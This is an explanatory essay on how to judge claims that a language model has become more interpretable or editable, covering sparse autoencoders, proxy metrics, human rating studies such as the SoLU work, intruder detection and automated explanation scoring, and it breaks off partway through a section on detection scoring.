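# How to tell whether a language model has really become more interpretable or more editable

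## What it means for a model to become more interpretable or editable

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by looking at what happens inside it. This is hard for language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly because of how they are trained. Engineers specify a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but nobody chooses or labels what those numbers end up doing.

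In the useful sense, a model has become more interpretable if people can predict its behaviour better than before, and more editable if they can make a change they chose in advance without side effects. Some researchers try to improve interpretability by changing the architecture or training so that the model's parts have clearer roles. Others leave the model alone and build better tools for reading it. Work on editability aims to change one fact or habit of a model while leaving the rest as it was. Nearly every claim of improvement comes with a score, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

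### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text are its activations, as distinct from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP, so its activation is a single number.

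A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing it fire.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents internally. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most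 texts, thousands of them can share 512 neurons with only occasional interference. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear together, so one neuron can help represent both.

It is still a hypothesis that large models represent concepts as single directions in superposition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and that some representations do not look like single directions. They also require that a "feature" both predict the presence of a concept through its activity and causally affect how the model expresses that concept. Many candidate features meet only the first condition.

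### Reading activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use,

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$ (with length one), $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Each entry is a latent. Bricken and colleagues call the entries features, but a latent may or may not match a feature that the model uses, so it helps to keep the two words apart. The encoder computes the strengths as

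$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

averaged over a very large sample, 8 billion data points in this case. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, penalises total activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

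Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that count changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they use the L1 penalty instead. The length of each $d_i$ is fixed because otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to compensate. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where latents come out too weak even when the thing they track is clearly present. Some later designs avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

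Two cheap numbers usually serve to grade the result. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for single domains, writes them as

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The left-hand measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and $L_0$ is the average number of active latents per input. An SAE that may use more latents can reconstruct more, so improving one measure tends to worsen the other. A check that takes more compute is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bricken and colleagues found that their main dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, where 0% corresponds to deleting the layer's output and 100% to leaving it unchanged.

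None of these numbers measures human understanding. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that could guide them as test loss guides ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. The total information in the dictionary and the data looked like a principled candidate, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a mixture of inspection by eye, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

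### Four things that can improve

A claim of better interpretability may concern the model, the dictionary, the written explanations of its latents, or the ability to make a chosen change. Papers easily shift from one of these meanings to another, but a gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in another.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attached to a finished model approximates the model's computation from outside, and its reconstruction error leaves some of that computation unexplained. Changing the model itself, as with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, seems more thorough than attaching an SAE.

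Bricken and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one on-off neuron and there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the token in A with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

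Bricken and colleagues conclude that architecture alone cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about recent designs, which they say perform competitively. Both can be right, since a model can become much more interpretable without every unit becoming monosemantic.

A dictionary improves, by the usual proxies, when it reconstructs more of the model's activations with fewer active latents, but the model itself has not changed. Barez and colleagues report that such gains do not reliably carry over to downstream tasks. The gains can even make explanation harder. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents, one latent covered base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In their dictionary of 4,096, three latents covered it, one firing mainly on the letters, one on the digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. "Fires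 on base64" was a decent explanation of the single latent, but it does not distinguish the three from one another.

Explanations can also improve without any change to the model or the dictionary. To explain a latent, a person or a language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a sentence about what they share. Automated scores test whether a judge model can use that sentence to predict the latent's activity. In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) adopts, the score is the fraction of unseen passages for which the judge correctly predicts whether the latent fires. A stronger explainer can raise this score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

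Being able to control a model's behaviour is different from understanding it. Someone who compares activations and finds a direction that switches refusals on and off can use it, perhaps with no idea how the model arrives at a refusal. Barez and colleagues note that such a direction may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Researchers can also locate a mechanism and confirm its causal role, yet still not control the behaviour reliably, because other components may compensate when one changes. Editability therefore needs its own tests of whether an edit changed its target and left related behaviour unchanged.

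### Reliability, validity and faithfulness

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, gives repeatable readings but is a poor way to measure height. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An arbitrary function of an SAE's latents could give the same result every time, but it would not measure the SAE's quality. Low reliability is also a problem, because a difference smaller than the noise can't be distinguished from it.

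An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes. Establishing this takes a lot of work. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. These figures support the label as an account of when the latent fires, but they don't show whether the model uses what the latent detects. The SAE learns from activations alone, so it could pick up a pattern in the text that later computation ignores.

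The researchers removed the latent's contribution, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. When they held the latent at a high value, the generated text matched the label. These downstream effects are independent evidence because the SAE had no access to them during training. The case is strong, but it covers only one of a handful of latents that the researchers picked because they were easy to analyse. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers across the field focus more on how understandable an explanation is than on whether it is faithful, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

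### Why every metric is a stand-in

Checking validity would be simple if someone had a list of the features a model really uses. No such list exists for any real language model, and good reconstruction cannot supply one. Suppose that activations do come from a true dictionary $D^*$ with true strengths $z^*$, plus a little noise $\epsilon$:

$$h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$$

The problem is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to the order and scale of their entries. Classical results guarantee this when the directions are nearly orthogonal. According to Barez and colleagues, language models probably violate that condition, in which case several different sparse combinations can produce the same activations. SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their latents. There may also be no definite list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic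 on whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Chanin avoids this problem by using artificial activations, which a program makes by mixing 16,384 known directions. Because the directions are known, Chanin can grade an SAE accurately and test whether a metric matches that grade. But the artificial data contain no language, so the method cannot check scores that depend on written explanations, and a metric that works on artificial data could still fail on a real model.

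On real models, the remaining option is to check whether the proxy metrics agree with one another. In Chanin's tests, they agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (rank correlation 0.44) and hardly at all when the SAEs were close variants of one design (0.08). Noise explains part of that disagreement, but researchers typically compare close variants, so the choice of metric can determine which SAE ranks best.

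### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Because the metrics are proxies, a comparison has to rule out ways of improving the scores without making the model more interpretable or editable. The first to rule out is a loss of capability. A weaker model may have less in it to explain, and Gao and colleagues list lost expressive power among the drawbacks of several interpretable designs. Two models should therefore predict text about equally well before anyone compares their interpretability.

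Dictionary size matters almost as much. With the method unchanged, increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 131,072 latents raised Bricken and colleagues' figure for preserved prediction from 79% to 94.5%. Comparisons should also match sparsity, because allowing more active latents improves reconstruction. Barez and colleagues warn that even at matched sparsity, a method may beat an older L1 SAE partly because the L1 penalty shrinks that baseline's latent activations.

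The SAEs being compared should be trained on matching text and tested on matching text. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made latents look sharper. The last condition, equal effort spent on explaining the latents, is the easiest to overlook. Bricken and colleagues also found that some latents made no sense at first but became clear on closer inspection. A researcher who spends an afternoon on a new dictionary's latents and ten minutes on the old one's will find the new one clearer. With automated scoring, equal effort means using the same explainer, prompt, judge and number of examples for both dictionaries.

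### Counting units or counting computation

Suppose all five conditions hold. The ranking can still depend on what gets counted. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a clear meaning | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the explained variance those latents carry | 30% | 50% |
| Share of all variance they carry, if each SAE explains 80% | 24% | 40% |

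If a rater samples latents uniformly at random, about 60% will be clear in dictionary A and 40% in dictionary B. If the rater samples them in proportion to the variance they carry, about 30% will be clear in A and 50% in B. Both measurements are valid, but A will look more interpretable in a paper that reports only the share of clear latents. The average unclear latent in A carries three and a half times as much variance as the average clear one, so a reader who understands every clear latent in A still misses 70% of the variance.

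The comparison in the bottom row also depends on how much of the variance A and B each explain. If A had explained 90% and B only 50%, the clear latents would account for 27% and 25% of the total, and A would be ahead again. Adding the shares of separate latents is also only roughly correct when their directions overlap.

Variance is only a proxy for computation, because a direction that varies little can still affect the output. Bricken and colleagues' 79% is a closer measure, but it counts the contribution of every latent, including those that nobody can explain. The direct test is to replace the latents' activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how well the model still performs.

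Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran that test on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, used the explanation and the text to estimate how active the latent should be, and the researchers fed those estimates back into Pythia. When they used estimates for every latent, Pythia's predictions worsened about as much as if they had set the MLP's output to zero.

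The explanations failed mainly because they were too broad. A predictor that correctly identifies 99% of silent latents as silent still raises about 320 false alarms per token, ten times the number of active latents. The measured rate was around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. An explanation can be wrong that often and still look convincing beside a list of texts on which the latent fires.

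This result comes from one layer of a small model, with short explanations and a modest predictor. It also depends on how the researchers calibrated the estimates. When they calibrated against the true distribution of activity, the rewritten model did beat the zeroed one. The usual automated scores were still informative, since latents with higher scores had more accurate explanations, and replacing those latents did less harm than replacing a random selection.

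## Human judgements of neurons and features

Researchers check most other interpretability scores against human opinion. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, accept a language model as a judge only if its judgements correlate strongly with people's. But human ratings can also change depending on what researchers show and ask the raters.

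### What raters see and what they answer

A program runs a large body of text through the model and records how strongly one unit (a neuron or an SAE latent) fires on each token. It then builds a page of example texts with the active tokens shaded. Many pages also list the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. A human rater looks for a pattern and answers a question about it.

The question raters are asked differs from paper to paper. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which compares three SAE designs, five raters answered yes, maybe or no to whether each latent was mostly monosemantic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers scored each unit from 0 to 100. These results can't be converted into one another, and even two yes-or-no studies may apply different standards.

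Blinding means hiding from the rater which model or method a unit comes from. It matters because the raters are often the people who invented the method. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposed a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) design and mixed its latents with those of the older design in random order. Five raters judged 150 latents from one language model and seven judged 192 from another, without knowing which SAE or layer each latent came from.

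Random sampling stops researchers from showing only their clearest units. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, human raters gave randomly chosen latents a mean score of 52.8, while latents from two of the paper's circuits averaged 62.3 and 81.5. A paper that showed only latents from its example circuits would make its dictionary look much clearer than it is.

The result also depends on which latents the researchers sample. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random latents per SAE after removing dead latents, meaning those that never fired in 100,000 inputs. That is reasonable, since nobody can interpret a latent that never fires, but the resulting percentage describes only live latents. If 40% of all latents were dead and 80% of the live ones were clear, only 48% of all latents would be clear.

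Those two authors rated each latent together, so their study can't show whether they would have agreed independently. When raters work separately, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Two raters who each call 95% of latents clear, choosing them at random, will agree about 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

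In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers independently sorted 40 latents into three categories by how each latent's input side relates to its output side. They agreed on only 70% of the latents, though this was well above chance (kappa = 0.576).

### The SoLU study

In 2022, before SAEs became the standard tool, a team at the AI company Anthropic tried to make the neurons themselves easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the step in an MLP that turns each neuron's input into its activation. The usual choice at the time, GeLU, treats each neuron separately and multiplies its input $x$ by roughly $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax instead, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

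$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

One large input keeps most of its size and suppresses the others, while a feature whose signal is spread evenly over many neurons comes out weak. The researchers hoped this would push the model to give each feature its own neuron.

*Softmax Linear Units* compares pairs of models trained with and without SoLU at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). Three of its authors rated 60 neurons from each model, 600 in all, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater had one to two minutes to find a pattern in about 20 snippets of text on which the neuron fired strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

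In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, this smaller increase is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. In that case, the SoLU neurons in the large model might be as interpretable as those in the small ones but take longer to interpret. Alternatively, SoLU may work less well in very deep models. A two-minute test can't distinguish these explanations.

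The size of the gain also depended on the rater. All three raters found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but for ordinary neurons the figure was about 40% for two raters and only about 20% for the third, who was less willing to ignore small activations. Blinding prevents favouritism but doesn't remove such differences in standards.

SoLU on its own made the models worse at predicting text, so that they performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after the SoLU repaired this. The SoLU models then matched ordinary models to within about 5% of model size, so the comparison of their neurons was fair on capability. But in that comparison, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, which suggests that SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

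### How LayerNorm can let hidden features through

LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. The result doesn't depend on the vector's overall size, so a vector and a copy one tenth its size come out the same. This is a problem for SoLU, which discourages spread-out features by making them small.

Take a layer with eight neurons and two possible signals, one on a single neuron and one spread over four:

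| | One neuron | Spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) | (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0) |
| Largest entry after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.18 |
| Largest entry after LayerNorm | 2.65 | 1 |

For the first signal, the softmax gives the active neuron a weight of $e^4/(e^4+7) \approx 0.89$, so its activation is about 3.55. For the second, each active neuron gets a weight of $e/(4e+4) \approx 0.18$ and an equal activation. SoLU has increased the ratio between the active neurons' values in the two signals from 4:1 to about 19:1, and a rater looking at these numbers will conclude that the spread-out signal has almost disappeared.

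LayerNorm then restores the spread-out signal. The vector with a single peak has a mean of about 0.44 and a standard deviation of about 1.17, so its peak becomes about 2.65. The spread-out vector has a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.09 each, so its four active entries become exactly 1 and the other four become −1. The two vectors now have the same length, and the ratio of their peaks is smaller than at the start. The rest of the model receives the spread-out signal at full strength, but the raters saw only the activations before LayerNorm.

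The spread-out signal stays weak when a single-neuron signal is also present. If the input is (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0), the four entries of 1 end up only about 0.04 above the entries of 0. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are active, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

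The softmax denominator drops out of the calculation altogether:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Dividing by the sum over neurons therefore has no effect on what the model does. It only changes the activations that a rater sees.

To look for hidden features in a real model, one author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand of its activations by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before, as one would expect if LayerNorm lets hidden features through. The check was informal and the author was not blinded, but the difference was striking.

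Elhage and colleagues still called SoLU a net gain, because they now understood many more features than before. Earlier work had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons, including separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They also warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone looking only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

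This is a good argument if the aim is to find places to start reading a model, but it is weaker evidence that the model as a whole became more interpretable. The hidden features don't line up with neurons, so raters could not see them as units in the sample, however many neurons they looked at.

In a note later added to the paper, the researchers say that top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would predict the neuron's behaviour in general, but further experiments made them doubt that it does, especially once people optimise for clear top examples.

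### Rating weak activations as well as strong ones

Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the SoLU authors, designed their 2023 human study to avoid this weakness. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum and sampled evenly from all of them. The rater formed one interpretation of the unit and then scored intervals separately against it, using this rubric:

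| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks on the third line has no misfits to score on the fourth. One author scored 412 intervals from 162 units without knowing whether each unit was a neuron or a latent. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

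The gap is so large that it is hard to doubt the latents were clearer than the neurons. The exact medians are less reliable because they come from one rater and a one-layer model. The latents fitted their interpretations less well when they activated weakly. Bricken and colleagues suggest this could happen if an SAE learned a direction at a slight angle to the true one.

Differences between SAE designs are much smaller. *Jumping Ahead* also showed raters examples from the full range of activations, and they gave similar ratings to the three designs, spread over 81 SAEs. People may be able to tell latents from neurons but still miss a modest difference between two dictionaries.

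### Finding the example that does not belong

A rater who says that a latent "makes sense" may be wrong, and the rating alone gives no way to tell. Intruder detection replaces the opinion with a task that has a right answer. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the judge sees five short texts and has to pick the intruder. Four of the texts activate the latent at similar strengths, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

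Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, whether or not they can name the pattern. This requires no written explanation, so the score doesn't depend on the explainer's skill or on whether a short sentence can describe what the latent responds to.

They acted as the human judges for 105 latents from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four matching texts came from the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

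Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, then did the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in a preprint of the same study, also compared two human judges with each other on a smaller set:

| Judges compared | Latents | Trials per latent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Claude | 105 | 10–20 for people, 50 for Claude | 0.83 |
| Person 1 and person 2 | 40 | 3–5 | 0.87 |
| Claude and each of these two people | 40 | 3–5 for people | 0.86 and 0.69 |

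The correlation of 0.83 is good evidence that Claude could stand in for these particular people. A human score based on 15 trials has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and such noise usually lowers a correlation, so the underlying agreement may be even closer. The comparison between the two people is much less reliable, partly because a score based on four trials per latent can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

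Despite the high correlation, people mostly did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose took this as a good sign, because it suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see. But that model dates from 2024, and a stronger judge might find such patterns and rate a dictionary as clearer than people find it. A weaker judge would rate it as less clear. In the preprint, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones.

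Agreement figures can also vary widely with the measure used. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a test based on written explanations for 30 latents. GPT-5-mini matched their answers on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74. If most predictions are easy, nearly all latents get similar scores, and the few disagreements have a large effect on the ranking. The correlation is therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to rank latents.

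Some evaluations use no people. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated 75 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and the correlation between their ratings was also 0.74. This agreement is some evidence of reliability, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a latent means the same thing when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly. In this version, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. If the latent tracked a single yes-or-no property, the judge should have had to guess. Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 latents. It found the odd text 51% of the time when that text was a weak example among four of the strongest, but did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, when it was a strong example among four weak ones. Paulo and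 Belrose conclude that most of the latents cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

### What a controlled experiment adds

The 20% baseline is calculated by assuming that a judge who doesn't understand the latent has nothing else to go on, which can be false. When *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied intruder detection to a protein model, the judge was right in 48% of trials where the intruder had an unusual number of marks and in 32% of the others.

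Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this kind of shortcut in people. They studied vision models, where researchers had long used a similar test. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the options.

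The correction reverses the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. In an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above it. The control was needed to show that the published ranking depended on how easy it was to guess.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, participants click on the part of a new image where they expect the feature to appear. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and say how confident they are. The researchers chose features that mattered for each model's decisions on a shared set of images, and scored the clicks on a scale where chance performance had the same value for every model. They analysed about 13,400 responses from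 377 people who had passed practice trials and attention checks, whereas most studies of language models rely on the judgements of a few authors.

Participants' confidence ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the features. Of the six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating, 3.68 out of 5, but it came last on both the clicking task and how well people's descriptions agreed. This is the clearest evidence here that a model's features can seem understandable to people who have misunderstood them. However, the evidence comes from images, and a separate model scored how well the descriptions fitted, so the finding needs repeating with text.

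A pilot for the same study also helps show how to use a fixed amount of raters' time. The researchers took detailed ratings of 80 neurons and simulated designs that needed fewer ratings. Using 30 neurons gave a more stable estimate of the model's overall score than keeping all 80 but asking only three questions about one image for each. Rating more units is therefore usually better than rating each one more often when the claim is about a whole model or dictionary. A claim about one latent needs repeated trials on that latent.

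### Causal role and the units without a label

Top examples do not show whether the model uses a unit. Bricken and colleagues' rubric partly addresses this by giving points when the output tokens a latent promotes make sense, but a latent could get none of those points and still score 11 out of 14. They considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Their model has only one layer, so a unit's effect on the output is nearly direct. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel that effect, so a list of promoted tokens is weaker evidence, and researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

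Examples of a unit firing also leave out the cases where it should have fired but didn't. The SoLU raters saw such a case only if it happened to appear in the same snippet as a firing. So a neuron that fired on only half of all phrases about music would have looked to them like a neuron for music.

A unit that nobody can label may be polysemantic, or it may track something real that the rater didn't recognise. The two authors who rated attention SAE features expected to miss some abstract ones because the display they used made such features hard to spot. A low score therefore depends on the display and the time allowed as well as the unit, and units that nobody can label may still contribute much to the model's computation.

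## Automated scoring of feature explanations

People can rate a few hundred neurons or latents, but a single SAE can have more than 100,000 latents. Researchers therefore use one language model, the explainer, to write the explanations. A second model, the judge, tests each explanation by using it to predict where the unit fires in texts not given to the explainer.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach at OpenAI. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated it most. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then used it to predict the neuron's activity. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8 out of 1. It also reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly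 and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

### From activating texts to an average score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of the pipeline for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. In one large SAE, 15% of the latents never fired on this text, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data. The choice of text therefore affects which latents the final average covers.

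The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, was given 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Passages drawn only from the strongest activations tend to produce concise explanations that fail on weaker ones. Sampling evenly across the whole range sometimes produces explanations too broad to mean much. Latents that depend on more than 32 tokens of context will probably get poor explanations with either sampling method.

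The judge needs test passages where the latent fires and passages where it doesn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why researchers can't draw these passages at random. If a latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, there is about a 90% chance that it never fires in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, which leaves the explanation untested. To compare explanations, Paulo and colleagues chose 100 passages per latent where it fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it didn't.

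The last step is to average the scores over latents, usually with equal weight for each. Zhang and Wang found that in dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently firing latents typically contribute 7.8% of the total activation on an input. In some SAEs, the latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret, so an equal-weight average overstated how interpretable those SAEs were.

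### Simulation

Bills and colleagues' score is now called simulation. The judge estimates the unit's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the judge's estimate, and the bars mark averages. As an example, take a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which EleutherAI, the research group behind the open pipeline, used in 2024 to show how explanations go wrong. "Fires on the word stop" is too broad, and "fires on stop after don't" is too narrow. The activations below are invented, and the test texts are "Please don't stop" and "I won't stop at the bus stop":

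| | Please | don't | stop | I | won't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from the broad explanation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Estimate from the narrow explanation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad explanation scores 0.76 and the narrow one 0.67. Guessing 10 instead of 8 costs nothing, because correlation ignores the overall scale.

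If the second text had ended at "I won't stop", the broad explanation would have scored a perfect 1. Its score drops only when the test includes a "stop" on which the latent does not activate. If nine in ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text were of this kind, the correlation for the broad explanation over a whole corpus would be only about 0.32, the square root of one tenth.

Bills and colleagues tested each explanation on a mixture of the neuron's top texts and random ones. This saves money, but a random text rarely contains a specific word such as "stop", so an explanation that is too broad can keep a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 metrics for this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They either deleted half of a concept's correct labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, or added extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. The score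 on a sound metric should fall in both cases. Correlation passed this test on the full data but failed it on the mixture of top and random texts.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't show what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

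### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge reads whole passages and picks the ones that it thinks activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little, because an SAE latent is silent almost everywhere, and most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it fires at all. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{silent passages rejected}}{\text{all silent passages}}\right)$$

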